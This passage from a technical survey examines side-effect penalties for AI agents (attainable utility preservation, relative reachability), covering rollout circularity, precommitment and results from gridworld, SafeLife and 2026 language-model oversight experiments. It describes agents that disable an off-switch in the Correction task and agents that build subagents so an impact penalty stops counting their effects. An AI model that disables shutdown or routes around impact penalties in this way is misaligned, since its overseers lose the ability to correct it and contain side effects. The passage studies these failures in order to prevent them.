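Something similar can happen during retraining. Suppose the robot's first policy is to go out and close the door. Under the penalty computed from that policy, the best response is to go out and leave the door open, and the vase breaks. The next penalty includes the effect of this new policy, so the robot stays at home from then on. Retraining finds the foresighted policy, but only after a round in which the robot causes the damage.

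Repeated naivety can be worse than a single mistake. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that cares only about the current step and the next one. It can stop and collect a reward at any time, and the reward grows from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. Since the next reward is always larger, the agent always decides to wait one more step and never collects anything.

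One difficulty with the foresighted solution is that it may not be unique. For the waiting agent, Lattimore and Hutter find two subgame-perfect equilibria, meaning policies under which no player gains by changing its own action, whatever has happened before. In one, the agent would stop at every odd step and receives 1/2. In the other, it would stop at every even step and receives 2/3. Each player waits if the next player will stop, and stops if the next player will wait.

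Self-consistent policies under own-policy rollouts are equilibria of the same kind, in which the agent at each step takes its later choices as given. This is why the vase example could have several self-consistent policies. Lattimore and Hutter regard this lack of uniqueness as another reason to avoid time-inconsistent discounting altogether. It is likewise a reason to prefer inaction rollouts, which keep the agent's later choices out of the penalty.

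The parallel with discounting has limits, however. The door robot doesn't discount, so correcting its discount function would achieve nothing. Lattimore and Hutter also prove that slightly inconsistent discounting causes only slight losses, bounded by the sum of the changes in the discount weights over time, so rounding errors do little harm. Their theorem doesn't cover a penalty that changes with the agent's policy.

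In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, Miller and Yampolskiy (2019) criticise AI theorists for assuming that a rational agent must have time-consistent preferences. They point out that an agent without such preferences cannot automatically trust its future self to carry out its plans. The robot in the doorway has the same problem, although in its case the designer's choice of penalty created it.

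### Can the agent commit itself?

The robot could easily use Strotz's second form of precommitment by arranging a fine of more than 0.1 points for leaving the door open. It would never incur the fine. A designer could get the same result by choosing the robot's complete policy in advance and preventing the robot from reoptimising at the door, because going out and closing the door has the highest total when each policy is judged under its own penalty.

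But choosing whole policies in this way isn't always safe, as the example of the robot with a vase in its path showed. Being able to commit helps in the door example because the penalty correctly measures the harm once the robot's later action is fixed.

Commitments also remove flexibility. Strotz thought that people precommit less often than one might expect because they are uncertain about their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. A robot committed to closing the door may shut it on someone following it out with a pram. The robot also gains nothing from a commitment it can cancel once outside, so the commitment must withstand the robot's later attempts to change its own behaviour.

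If the agent can't commit itself, the designer has to compute the foresighted policy. This is easy in the door example because the robot makes only two decisions, and the designer can start with the last one. It can be much harder in problems without a last step. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, study agents whose rewards depend on the time and state from which they evaluate the future. They note that even a problem with finitely many states may have no deterministic equilibrium. Lattimore and Hutter prove that one exists in their setting, but they allow the policy to depend on the agent's whole history.

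Cao and Wang add a bonus for randomness to the reward and prove that an equilibrium then exists. The proof allows infinitely many states and unbounded rewards, under conditions that limit how fast the rewards can grow. As the bonus shrinks to zero, some sequence of these equilibria approaches an equilibrium of the original problem, and that equilibrium may still require the agent to randomise.

They also analyse an algorithm that repeatedly evaluates the current policy and computes a randomised response to it. If the agent discounts the future strongly enough, the algorithm converges quickly to the only equilibrium of the problem with the bonus. With weaker discounting, it may not converge. In one two-state example, there is still only one such equilibrium, but the algorithm can end up alternating forever between two other policies.

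A large bonus makes the computed policy a poor approximation to an equilibrium of the original problem, while a small one requires stronger discounting before Cao and Wang can guarantee convergence. Their results don't apply directly to own-policy rollouts, where the reward depends on the policy itself as well as the point of evaluation. But the designer faces the same kind of calculation, because the best action now depends on what the agent will do later, when it will choose again.

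## Can the circularity enter without rolling out the agent's own policy?

Yes, it can. The published penalties don't depend on the agent's policy because the simulated agent does nothing after the pause and the deviation measure values each auxiliary goal under the best policy for that goal. A designer who keeps the inaction rollout can still introduce the dependence by valuing the goals differently. The dependence can also arise with the formula unchanged, if people or machines around the agent respond to its policy.

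### Values under the agent's actual behaviour

AUP asks how well the agent could do at an auxiliary goal if it tried. Suppose a designer instead asks how well the goal would fare if the agent carried on as usual. The penalty becomes

PENALTYπ(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢπ(s, a) − Qᵢπ(s, ∅)|,

where π is the agent's own policy and

Qᵢπ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) + γ E[Qᵢπ(s′, a′)].

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that π chooses there. In AUP, a′ is instead the best next action for goal i, regardless of what the agent would actually do. Because π chooses a′ here, the penalty can change whenever π changes.

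The house with the one-way door to the cellar shows how much it can change. As before, the auxiliary goal gives one point for every step in the kitchen, the robot starts in the hall, and γ = 0.9. The table gives the penalties before scaling.

| Policy used to value the kitchen goal | Penalty for entering the cellar | Penalty for entering the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy for the goal, as in AUP | 8.1 | 0.9 |
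| Own policy: go to the kitchen and stay | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| Own policy: stay in the current room | 0 | 9 |
| Own policy: head for the cellar | 0 | 0.9 |

An option the robot never uses has no value under the robot's own policy, so the robot can destroy it without penalty. This is true even of the robot that stays where it is. That robot also incurs a penalty of 9 for stepping into the kitchen, because the formula assumes it will then stay there forever.

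If the task gives 1 point for entering the cellar, AUP keeps the robot out whenever λ is above about 0.12. With own-policy values, no λ rules out entering. A robot that intends to go straight from the hall to the cellar incurs no penalty for doing so, and this plan is self-consistent at every λ. Scaling the penalty would not help, because the usual scale is the value of the auxiliary goals after a pause, which is zero for this robot, so the formula would divide by zero.

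This penalty contains an own-policy rollout even though the designer never simulates one. When auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, the discounted total under π is the own-policy rollout value with Rᵢ in place of V, divided by 1 − γ. The earlier existence proof from Kakutani's theorem therefore still applies to the unscaled penalty, and there may again be several solutions. A designer can also introduce these values by accident if the learning algorithm estimates them from the agent's own behaviour.

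Using non-optimal values doesn't always create a circularity. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes a method whose value functions may belong to other agents with different abilities and need not be optimal. The designer can compute these values in advance if a fixed model describes how the other agents behave and their values don't depend on what the first agent will do later.

Sometimes, though, the designer wants to measure the agent's future behaviour. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes rewarding a robot for increasing people's ability to reach a wide range of goals. Someone who can choose freely between four rooms has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power. Suppose only the robot can unlock the door to three of them. The person has 2 bits if the robot will unlock the door and none if it won't. A measure that assumed the best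 robot behaviour for each goal would give 2 bits in both cases, crediting the robot with help it never provides. Heitzig and Potham therefore compute each person's chances of reaching each goal under the robot's actual policy. Those chances determine the robot's reward, which determines its policy.

Fixing the model of human behaviour first removes part of the circle. In that model, each person expects the robot to take the worst action it has not committed to avoid, so human behaviour depends on the robot's commitments but not on its plans. Backward induction then resolves the rest of the circle, giving a unique solution, if the environment never returns to an earlier state. In other environments, the robot's side of the equations has a solution after a small correction that keeps certain quantities away from zero, but the solution may not be unique.

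Heitzig and Potham are also unsure whether learning will converge. To limit the spread of errors, they make the robot's probability of choosing each action change smoothly with that action's estimated value. In a small gridworld with one person, the robot learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way. This is encouraging, but five runs in one small world are weak evidence that learning will converge elsewhere.

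*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), the later version of the theory, keeps this dependence and describes it as an instance of performative reinforcement learning. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) points out that a deployed objective would also add up power over the states that the robot's policy visits, so the policy would affect both which states count and how much power people have in each.

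### When the imagined pursuer is also penalised

AUP uses an imagined agent that pursues each auxiliary goal without restraint. A commenter on Armstrong's post about subagents thought the impact penalty should apply to this imagined agent too, and suggested subtracting the penalty from every auxiliary reward "in a fixpointy way". Armstrong didn't understand the suggestion, and the commenter gave no formula. The derivation that follows does not come from published work.

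Take one auxiliary goal with rewards R(s, a) between 0 and 1, which may depend on the action as well as the state, and let ω be the penalty weight. The value of a state for the penalised pursuer is

V(s) = maxₐ {R(s, a) − ωD(s, a) + γ E[V after a]},

and the penalty is the gap between next-state values:

D(s, a) = |E[V after a] − E[V after ∅]|.

Each formula contains the other, so a designer cannot simply compute one first.

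To show that a solution exists, we start with any table of guesses for D whose entries lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), with a zero for every no-op. With the guesses fixed, the pursuer faces an ordinary Markov decision process, which has exactly one set of optimal values. These values cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), because no step's reward exceeds 1, and they cannot be negative, because the pursuer can take the no-op at every step and incur no penalty. The gaps between them therefore form another table within the same limits.

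This calculation is also continuous. If no entry of D changes by more than δ, no reward changes by more than ωδ, and no value changes by more than ωδ/(1 − γ). By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself has at least one fixed point, which here is a table D that the calculation returns unchanged.

For uniqueness, note that each new entry of D is a difference between two values, so it changes by at most 2ωδ/(1 − γ). If

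ω < (1 − γ)/2,

the calculation brings any two tables closer together. Two different solutions would both have to stay where they are, which is impossible, so there is only one. The designer can find it by starting from D = 0 and repeating the calculation. If the rewards depend only on the state, the first round gives the ordinary AUP penalty, apart from a factor of γ.

The limit is low, at 0.005 for γ = 0.99. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) used γ = 0.97, which gives a limit of 0.015, and raised the penalty weight to 0.1. The original AUP experiments by Turner and colleagues used a scaled penalty, with default settings of γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. No auxiliary value can exceed 250 at that γ, so dividing by the scale leaves an effective weight of at least about 0.0027, which is above the limit of 0.002. Neither experiment penalised the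 imagined pursuer, so their results stand, but a designer who did so at the same weights could not count on a unique penalty.

Above the limit there may be one solution or several. Suppose the auxiliary goal is to keep water flowing, worth 1 point per step, and the robot is working a hand pump. If it pauses, the water stops and that step earns nothing, but an automatic pump then takes over for good. With γ = 0.9, the state with the automatic pump is worth 10. Two solutions are possible once ω reaches 0.1:

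- The pursuer keeps pumping for ever, so its current state is also worth 10. The gap is zero, and pumping incurs no penalty.
- The pursuer pauses at once, so its current state is worth only 9. The gap is 1, and pumping for one more step would be worth 9.1 − ω, which is no better than pausing.

The same construction works for any γ once ω reaches 1 − γ, which is twice the limit in the proof.

In the house, by contrast, the solution is unique at every weight, but it may not be what the designer wants. The table uses the kitchen goal with γ = 0.9.

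| Weight ω | Value of the hall | D for entering the kitchen | D for entering the cellar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 or more | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As ω rises, the pursuer loses more by walking to the kitchen, so being in the hall is worth less to it. When ω is 0.9, the walk is no longer worthwhile, and locking the robot in the cellar for ever appears to cause no loss. Penalising the pursuer heavily therefore makes the measure stricter about gaining abilities and more lenient about losing them.

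Unlike the others, this circle does not involve the agent's own policy. The designer can solve for D from the environment and the auxiliary goals, choose among the solutions if there are several, and then train the agent on a fixed reward.

### Surroundings that respond to the policy

Circularity arises when other people or machines respond to the agent's policy itself, including what the agent would do in situations that haven't occurred. Responses to actions the agent has already taken don't cause circularity, because the state can record those actions.

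Bell and colleagues write the transition function as T(s, a, π) to allow for this. Even the effect of a no-op may then depend on π. If other drivers cut in front of cars they know are careful, a simulation in which the car does nothing will differ between a careful car and an aggressive one. The inaction rollout then depends on the agent's policy, even though the simulated agent never follows that policy.

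Optimal valuation has a similar difficulty, which Newcomb's problem illustrates. An open box always contains 5 points. A predictor puts 10 points in a closed box with a probability equal to the agent's probability of taking only that box. Whatever the predictor has done, taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking only the closed one. Suppose that these points are the reward for an auxiliary goal, and the designer wants to compute the optimal value of standing in front of the boxes.

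| The predictor responds to | Best choice for the goal | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of the imagined pursuer | closed box only | 10 |
| The agent's own policy, which is to take one box | both boxes | 15 |
| The agent's own policy, which is to take both boxes | both boxes | 5 |

In the last two rows, the value depends on the agent's policy even though the formula takes a maximum. In the first row, the value doesn't depend on the agent's policy, but the pursuer's best policy and the predictor's response are each defined in terms of the other. The usual recursive formula for optimal values also fails, because it maximizes over actions while holding the predictor's response fixed.

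Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021), in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, study environments that simulate the agent and base their outputs on its hypothetical behaviour. They argue that an agent must reflect on itself to do well in many of these environments, and propose using a battery of them to measure this ability. A penalty with own-policy rollouts has much the same structure, because the reward depends on what the agent would do after a pause that never happens.

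Stability results are weaker here than for a penalty that changes only the reward. Mandal proves that for all responses, even abrupt ones, an algorithm can find a mixture of policies that is "locally" stable, meaning that no alternative policy looks better when states are weighted by how often the deployed policies visit them. Such a mixture may still behave badly in states that the agent seldom reaches, including those it would reach only by pausing. Mandal's guarantee against every alternative policy allows an error of order γε/(1 − γ)³, where ε limits how far the policy can shift the transition probabilities. At γ = 0.9 this is about 900ε, ignoring a constant factor. Since total reward cannot exceed 10 in this setting, the guarantee means little unless ε is below about 0.01.

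A designer can avoid the circularity by assuming that people respond only to what they have seen. Heitzig and Potham (2026) reason that people can't observe the robot's policy, so in their model human behaviour depends on the robot's past actions and not on its plans. The assumption is reasonable for a new robot in a single household. It is less reasonable for a widely sold car, because drivers may have read about it or met others of the same type, as Bell and colleagues point out.

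### Machines that the agent has built

Armstrong's post on subagents describes a harder case, where the agent builds another machine whose behaviour depends on the agent's goal. The value of an auxiliary goal in the penalty is calculated as if the agent pursued that goal, but the real agent keeps pursuing its task. The machine may therefore behave differently in the two cases, so the simulated future may not represent the real one.

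The commenter who suggested the penalised pursuer objected that this description was circular. What the machine does depends on which of the agent's actions is best for the goal, and which action is best depends on what the machine does. The commenter proposed avoiding a paradox by using modal logic or by proving that a non-circular implementation exists. The commenter did not develop the modal logic idea, but some modal logics deal with what a formal system can prove. They can describe programs that act on what they can prove about each other, without assuming that either has already decided.

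Armstrong answered that the circularity disappears if the machine's program is known. The agent wrote that program, so it knows how the machine will respond to each action the agent could take, and it can compare the results and choose the best. The machine is then, in effect, an ordinary part of the environment, and the agent's optimal policy is well defined.

This answer works if the program responds to the agent's actions. If it responds to a judgement about the agent's aims, the commenter's worry remains, because that response can change abruptly. For example, if the environment makes "left" the better choice whenever the agent is more likely to go right, and "right" the better choice otherwise, then no policy is optimal given the response to it. Bell and colleagues believe that the response changes continuously with the policy in many realistic cases. Even an observer with the agent's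 source code would often have to estimate the agent's action probabilities from samples, so the expected response would change gradually with the policy.

The commenter also argued that a machine reading the agent's mind violates the "cartesian assumption", which treats the agent as separate from its environment. The standard definitions of AUP and relative reachability rely on this separation, because their transition probabilities depend only on the state and the action.

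Armstrong's earlier post, *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, argues that the stepwise baseline fails once such a machine exists. If the agent takes only no-ops from then on, each comparison is between two identical states, so nothing the machine does adds to the penalty. In the comments, Krakovna disputed how much damage such machines could do.

Krakovna replied that this was a problem of delayed effects, which inaction rollouts are supposed to catch. When the agent creates the machine, the rollout includes everything the machine does while the agent is inactive. In Armstrong's example, the auxiliary reward counted only the agent's own presses of a red button, and the machine never went to the button. If the reward counted presses by anyone and the machine did press the button, the agent would be penalized for creating it. Designers can also choose goals that help catch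 such effects, such as reaching any state other than the one before the machine existed. A rollout would reach that goal if the machine existed and would not otherwise.

Armstrong objected that this required a general way to identify subagents, and thought finding one was probably impossible. Krakovna answered that the designer needs to identify only the starting state. Armstrong also objected that a penalty for creating the machine isn't enough, because it must exceed the penalties for other ways of doing the task. Designers set λ low enough for the agent to do something useful, and creating a machine might be the useful plan with the lowest penalty.

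Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and gave a case in which building the machine might incur the smaller penalty. With the earlier figures, steering past fifty bends on the winding road adds up to a penalty of 11. If the agent instead builds a machine to steer, the car stays on the road in one rollout and crashes after two steps in the other. The agent then incurs a single penalty of 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. Krakovna considered this a general fault of inaction rollouts that researchers still needed to fix.

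The two agreed that once the machine exists and the agent takes only no-ops, the only rollout that matters for the comparison is the one from the moment of creation. The stepwise baseline in effect becomes an initial inaction baseline that starts at that moment. Armstrong argued that this also changes what the penalty restricts. AUP is meant to stop the agent from gaining the power to achieve auxiliary goals, but the machine is allowed to gain that power as long as it doesn't use it.

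Own-policy rollouts would seem to help, because the simulated agent then behaves like the real one and the machine has no reason to act differently in the simulation. Armstrong observed that they too amount to an initial inaction baseline from the machine's creation, since the agent's policy is to do nothing from then on. The commenter objected that a comparison that restarts at every step matches that baseline only at the first step. Armstrong replied that the later comparisons make no difference here, because they are all zero when the agent does nothing.

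Armstrong's equivalence holds only if the simulated agent in the baseline branch also remains inactive. If it resumes the policy that led to the machine, it builds the machine one step later, and the penalty measures only the delay. For a machine that immediately and permanently reduces a state's value from 1 to 0, that penalty is 0.1 at γ = 0.9, the same as for the robot that was going to break its vase at the next step anyway.

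## How do implementations compute the penalty, and what have experiments shown?

After the simulated agent pauses, every published implementation of relative reachability or attainable utility preservation (AUP) either keeps it inactive or ends the simulation. None lets it resume its own policy. The policy can still affect the penalty during training, because most of these agents estimate auxiliary values from their own experience, which depends on how they behave.

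| Implementation | Simulator | After the pause | Source of the auxiliary values | Does the agent's policy affect the estimates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability, 2019 (Krakovna and colleagues) | perfect model of no-ops | no-ops without end | moves the agent has made | during training |
| One-step AUP (Turner and colleagues) | none | no rollout | Q-learning alongside the task | during training |
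| Multi-step AUP (Turner) | perfect model | no-ops until step 9 | copied from the one-step agent | through the copied values |
| Future tasks, 2020 (Krakovna and colleagues) | none | no rollout | learned values for sampled goals | during training |
| AUP on SafeLife, 2020 (Turner and colleagues) | none | no rollout | separate network, trained first and frozen | no |
| *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, 2026 | none | no rollout | scores from other language models | no, but the penalty weight depends on past behaviour |

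### Relative reachability in gridworlds

In the 2019 revision of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability in gridworlds, small worlds where the agent moves from square to square. They trained the agent with Q-learning and used a perfect model to get the result of every no-op.

Their rollouts never end, but in a deterministic world the agent can compute the weighted average exactly by working backwards. Suppose a vase is on a conveyor belt and γ = 0.9. Once the vase is broken, the state stays the same if the agent does nothing, so the rollout value is 0. One step earlier, the vase is still whole, so the value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. One step before that, it is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, which matches the full sum.

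A designer could instead cut the sum off after n states, which carry 1 − γⁿ of the total weight. Nine states carry 61% of the weight at γ = 0.9 but only 3.5% at γ = 0.996, so when γ is close to 1, a short truncated average omits nearly all the weight unless the designer rescales the weights. The backwards calculation uses a function that returns the single state following a no-op, so it doesn't work when that state depends on chance. Averaging over the possible next states would fix this, but the model would have to supply their probabilities.

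The agent also has to learn which states it can reach. It starts by assuming that no state can be reached from any other, so it treats any route it hasn't discovered as nonexistent. Each time it moves from s to s′, it updates the reachability from every state it knows leads to s to every state it knows how to reach from s′.

Training lasted 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily from 100% to zero over the first 9,000 and stayed there for the last 1,000. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They compared relative reachability with AUP's deviation measure and with a simpler measure, unreachability, which is one minus the reachability of the baseline state from the actual state.

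| Task | Starting-state baseline | Initial inaction baseline | Stepwise inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | relative reachability and AUP take the sushi off the belt | all measures do well | all measures do well |
| Vase on a belt | all measures do well | most versions rescue the vase, then put it back | all measures do well |
| Box in the way | only unreachability fails | only unreachability fails | only unreachability fails |
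| Off-switch | no version disables the switch | relative reachability and AUP disable it if they count only losses | no result |

The box task requires the agent to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route wedges the box in a corner permanently. Unreachability fails because the agent can't restore the starting position whichever way it pushes, so both routes get the maximum penalty. The exceptions in the vase task are versions that count only losses and ignore how long it takes to reach a state. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so these versions don't penalize it and the agent has nothing to offset.

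An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 on the sushi task and 0.98 on the vase task, so these tasks mainly test whether a penalty introduces bad behaviour. The same agent scored zero on the box task, so that task tests whether a penalty prevents bad behaviour.

For each penalty and task, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one that scored best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. This tuning was generous, because a designer who had such a measure could use it as the reward. The results therefore show how each penalty performs at its best setting. The failures are more informative than the successes, because none of the eight weights prevented them.

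The off-switch environment has no stepwise result because the backwards calculation doesn't apply there. This is unfortunate, since switching off is the kind of delayed event that rollouts should catch. Krakovna and colleagues refer to the AUP experiments for that case.

### Attainable utility preservation in gridworlds

Turner's thesis contains the final version of those experiments. They use five small tasks, each with one side effect that the reward doesn't mention:

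- Options: pushing a crate into a corner.
- Damage: bumping into a person who is pacing back and forth.
- Correction: disabling an off-switch that would otherwise end the episode after two steps.
- Offset: rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back.
- Interference: stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

The one-step agent needs no simulator. It learns its task and 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals together over 6,000 episodes of at most 20 steps, with γ = 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The multi-step agents use its auxiliary values and plan nine steps ahead with a perfect model, scoring each action with the no-op rollouts to step 9. Turner found that rollout length made no difference as long as the rollout included the relevant event.

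| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Multi-step AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| One-step AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Multi-step, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Multi-step, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
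| Multi-step, counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, initial inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

The result for relative reachability comes from the earlier paper by Turner and colleagues. They expected relative reachability to pass all five tasks if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses, but they did not run that version.

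Correction is the only task that separates multi-step AUP from the one-step version. The agent can't reach its goal before the shutdown, so the best it can do is leave the switch alone and fail the task. If the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, pausing is worth 249 points and disabling the switch is worth one point more. After scaling, the one-step penalty is 0.67 × 1/249, or about 0.003, while reaching the goal earns 1.

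Raising λ doesn't help much. The one-step agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at those settings it never reached a goal square in any task. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every auxiliary value to zero, so the scaled penalty is 1 and the agent's net reward is 1 − λ.

Besides the rollout, this comparison also changes how the agent chooses actions. The one-step agent learns by trial and error, while the multi-step agent plans with a perfect model. The calculation above makes it likely that the rollout explains the difference in results. But the comparison covers only one task, and it is the main experimental evidence that inaction rollouts catch delayed effects.

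The gridworlds also don't test the main weakness of inaction rollouts. Unlike the jumping robot and the car on the winding road, an agent that stops acting in a gridworld doesn't fall or crash. Passing all five tasks is therefore little evidence of how the method would handle a moving vehicle.

### How the policy affects the estimates during training

For the first 4,000 episodes, the one-step agent chooses actions at random, so its data don't depend on what it has learned. For the last 2,000, it takes a random action about one time in five and otherwise chooses the action that looks best under its current estimate of the AUP reward. Its policy then determines which states it visits and so which auxiliary values it updates. Those values determine the penalty, which in turn shapes the policy.

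This loop is weaker than the one own-policy rollouts create, because the policy affects which entries the agent corrects but not their correct values. Enough exploration therefore removes the dependence, as in the convergence theorem for AUP.

The experiment doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions exactly, since exploration stops after 6,000 episodes and the learning rate stays at 1 instead of shrinking. With a learning rate of 1, each new estimate replaces the old one. This is harmless in these gridworlds because an action always has the same result in the same state, so there is no noise to average out.

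Relative reachability is more prone to error if exploration ends too soon. In the house with the one-way door to the cellar, the correct penalty for walking from the hall to the kitchen is 0.0475 before multiplying by λ. If the robot knows every route except the way back from the kitchen, the hall and the cellar seem unreachable from there, and the penalty becomes (1 + 0.9)/4 = 0.475, ten times the correct value. If this penalty deters the robot from going to the kitchen, it never discovers the way back and the error is never corrected.

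The error can also make a harmful move look better. A robot that has never found the pantry counts no loss there when it goes down to the cellar, so it estimates the penalty for that move as 0.475 instead of 0.68. Random exploration at the start of training makes both mistakes unlikely in a world with a few dozen states, but in a large world an agent may never try most of its options.

### Future tasks and a learned baseline

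*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna et al., 2020) removed the need for a model of no-ops. Its premise is that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete possible future tasks, each of which is to reach a randomly chosen state.

A reward of this kind would encourage the agent to save the sushi from the hungry person, since some future tasks involve sushi. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed a fixed baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start of the episode. Both agents set off for the future goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. If our agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the goal is worth γ raised to the larger of n and n′. For example, if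 our agent needs two steps and the reference agent needs five, our agent gets γ⁵, or 0.59 at γ = 0.9, so it gets no extra reward for being able to arrive sooner. In a deterministic world, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline.

This definition does not include the agent's own policy. The reference agent follows the baseline policy up to the present, and both agents then follow the best policy for the future goal. Krakovna and colleagues also describe a stepwise variant with inaction rollouts, but they recommend against it because it gives the agent no reason to close the front door behind it.

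In the experiments, the agent predicts the result of a no-op from the times it has tried one. If it has never tried one in a given state, it predicts that the state will not change. Early in training, it may therefore predict that a conveyor belt will stand still, and how soon it corrects this error depends on its own behaviour. In these gridworlds, the results were similar to those with an exact model.

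The table gives the average number of bad events per episode. In the Soko-coin tasks, the agent collects two or three coins, and boxes get in its way. The exact versions store a value for every pair of states, while the approximate versions use a neural network that takes a state and a goal as input.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
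| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks without a baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks with a baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks without a baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with a baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The baseline matters only in the sushi task, where something moves while the agent does nothing. The network prevents about two-thirds of the side effects in the hardest task, at a size where the exact method runs out of memory. Krakovna and colleagues chose how much importance to give future tasks without using the hidden score. They took the highest setting at which the agent still earned its full task reward, or 90% of it with the network. A designer could do the same in practice.

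Randomness creates a problem that a better network wouldn't solve. In an appendix, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase in the other 90%. Averaging over both cases can't express these two requirements. The comparison has to hold the random events fixed, so that the reference agent faces the same ones as the real agent. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, but the paper offers no way to do so outside a simulator.

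### A frozen auxiliary network on SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a much larger test. They thought relative reachability and AUP needed further research before anyone could apply them to it. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent walks through this world, creates or destroys cells, and earns points for some patterns. It should leave the green patterns alone, but its reward doesn't depend on them. The levels have billions of possible states, too many for a table with one entry per state.

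Turner and colleagues applied AUP to SafeLife in 2020 by training in three stages:

1. For 100,000 steps, the agent acts at random. A neural network learns to compress what the agent observes into a single number, and that number becomes the only auxiliary reward.
2. For the next million steps, a second network learns how well an agent could do at this auxiliary goal.
3. The second network is then frozen, and a new agent trains on the AUP reward for 3.9 million steps, while λ rises from 0.001 to 0.1.

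At each step of the third stage, the penalty is the difference between the frozen network's outputs for the chosen action and for the no-op, computed without a simulator or rollouts. The printed pseudocode puts the last two stages inside a further loop, which would mean returning to the auxiliary network after training the agent, but according to the description of the experiment, the network stays fixed. Even if the loop were run as printed, the agent's policy would not affect the penalty, because a separate auxiliary policy collects the data for that network.

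The frozen auxiliary values can still be wrong. The network learns the value of the auxiliary policy, which is only a stand-in for the best possible policy. It also learns mostly from states that the auxiliary policy visits, and the main agent may visit different ones. The agent's policy can't change the network's errors, but it determines which of them affect the penalty.

The benchmark scores side effects by comparing where the green cells are at the end of an episode with where they would have been without the agent. The scoring therefore uses the initial inaction baseline, while the penalty uses the stepwise one. The next table compares proximal policy optimization (PPO) with the AUP penalty to PPO without a penalty.

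| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | 28% | higher |
| Remove red patterns | about 75% | similar |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build grey patterns while new yellow cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

AUP clearly reduces side effects, and a single auxiliary goal was enough. Larger sets of goals did worse, and Turner and colleagues could not explain why. They tested the agents on the agents' training levels, and the results varied considerably between sets of levels.

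A simpler penalty on any difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks. In the last task, where the world changes by itself, an agent with that penalty usually earned no reward. The weakness of the starting-state baseline therefore also appears in a far larger environment.

Turner and colleagues suggested training the auxiliary goals and the main agent at the same time in future work, because training them separately takes more computing time. Each AUP run took 8 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 6 for PPO. Simultaneous training would rely on off-policy learning, which can estimate the value of one policy from data that another policy collected. It would also bring back the temporary dependence on the agent's policy that the gridworld agents had.

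### Language-model agents in 2026

The experiments so far belong to an earlier period of AI, when agents learned from scratch in small artificial worlds. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, William Overman and Mohsen Bayati apply the structure of AUP to language models that write software. They don't retrain the agent. Their method chooses among actions that the agent proposes, by maximising

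U(s, a) − λₜ Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|.

U is the agent's own rating of an action. Each qᵢ is a score from an overseer, which may be a weaker language model, rather than an auxiliary value. The action a₀ is a cautious action that the designer specifies for each state, rather than the no-op. The overseers score the two actions directly, and no one simulates what happens afterward.

The baseline's meaning has changed too. Krakovna and colleagues wanted it to represent what happens by default, even if that is harmful. Overman and Bayati assume that a₀ is safe, because their method falls back on it when the overseers object strongly enough.

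The penalty weight also changes during use. After each action the method observes a loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action did harm and 0 otherwise in the main experiment, and it sets

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α),

where α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate and η is a step size. If λ is high enough, the agent always takes the safe action, so the long-run rate of harm can't stay above α. Overman and Bayati prove this for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses.

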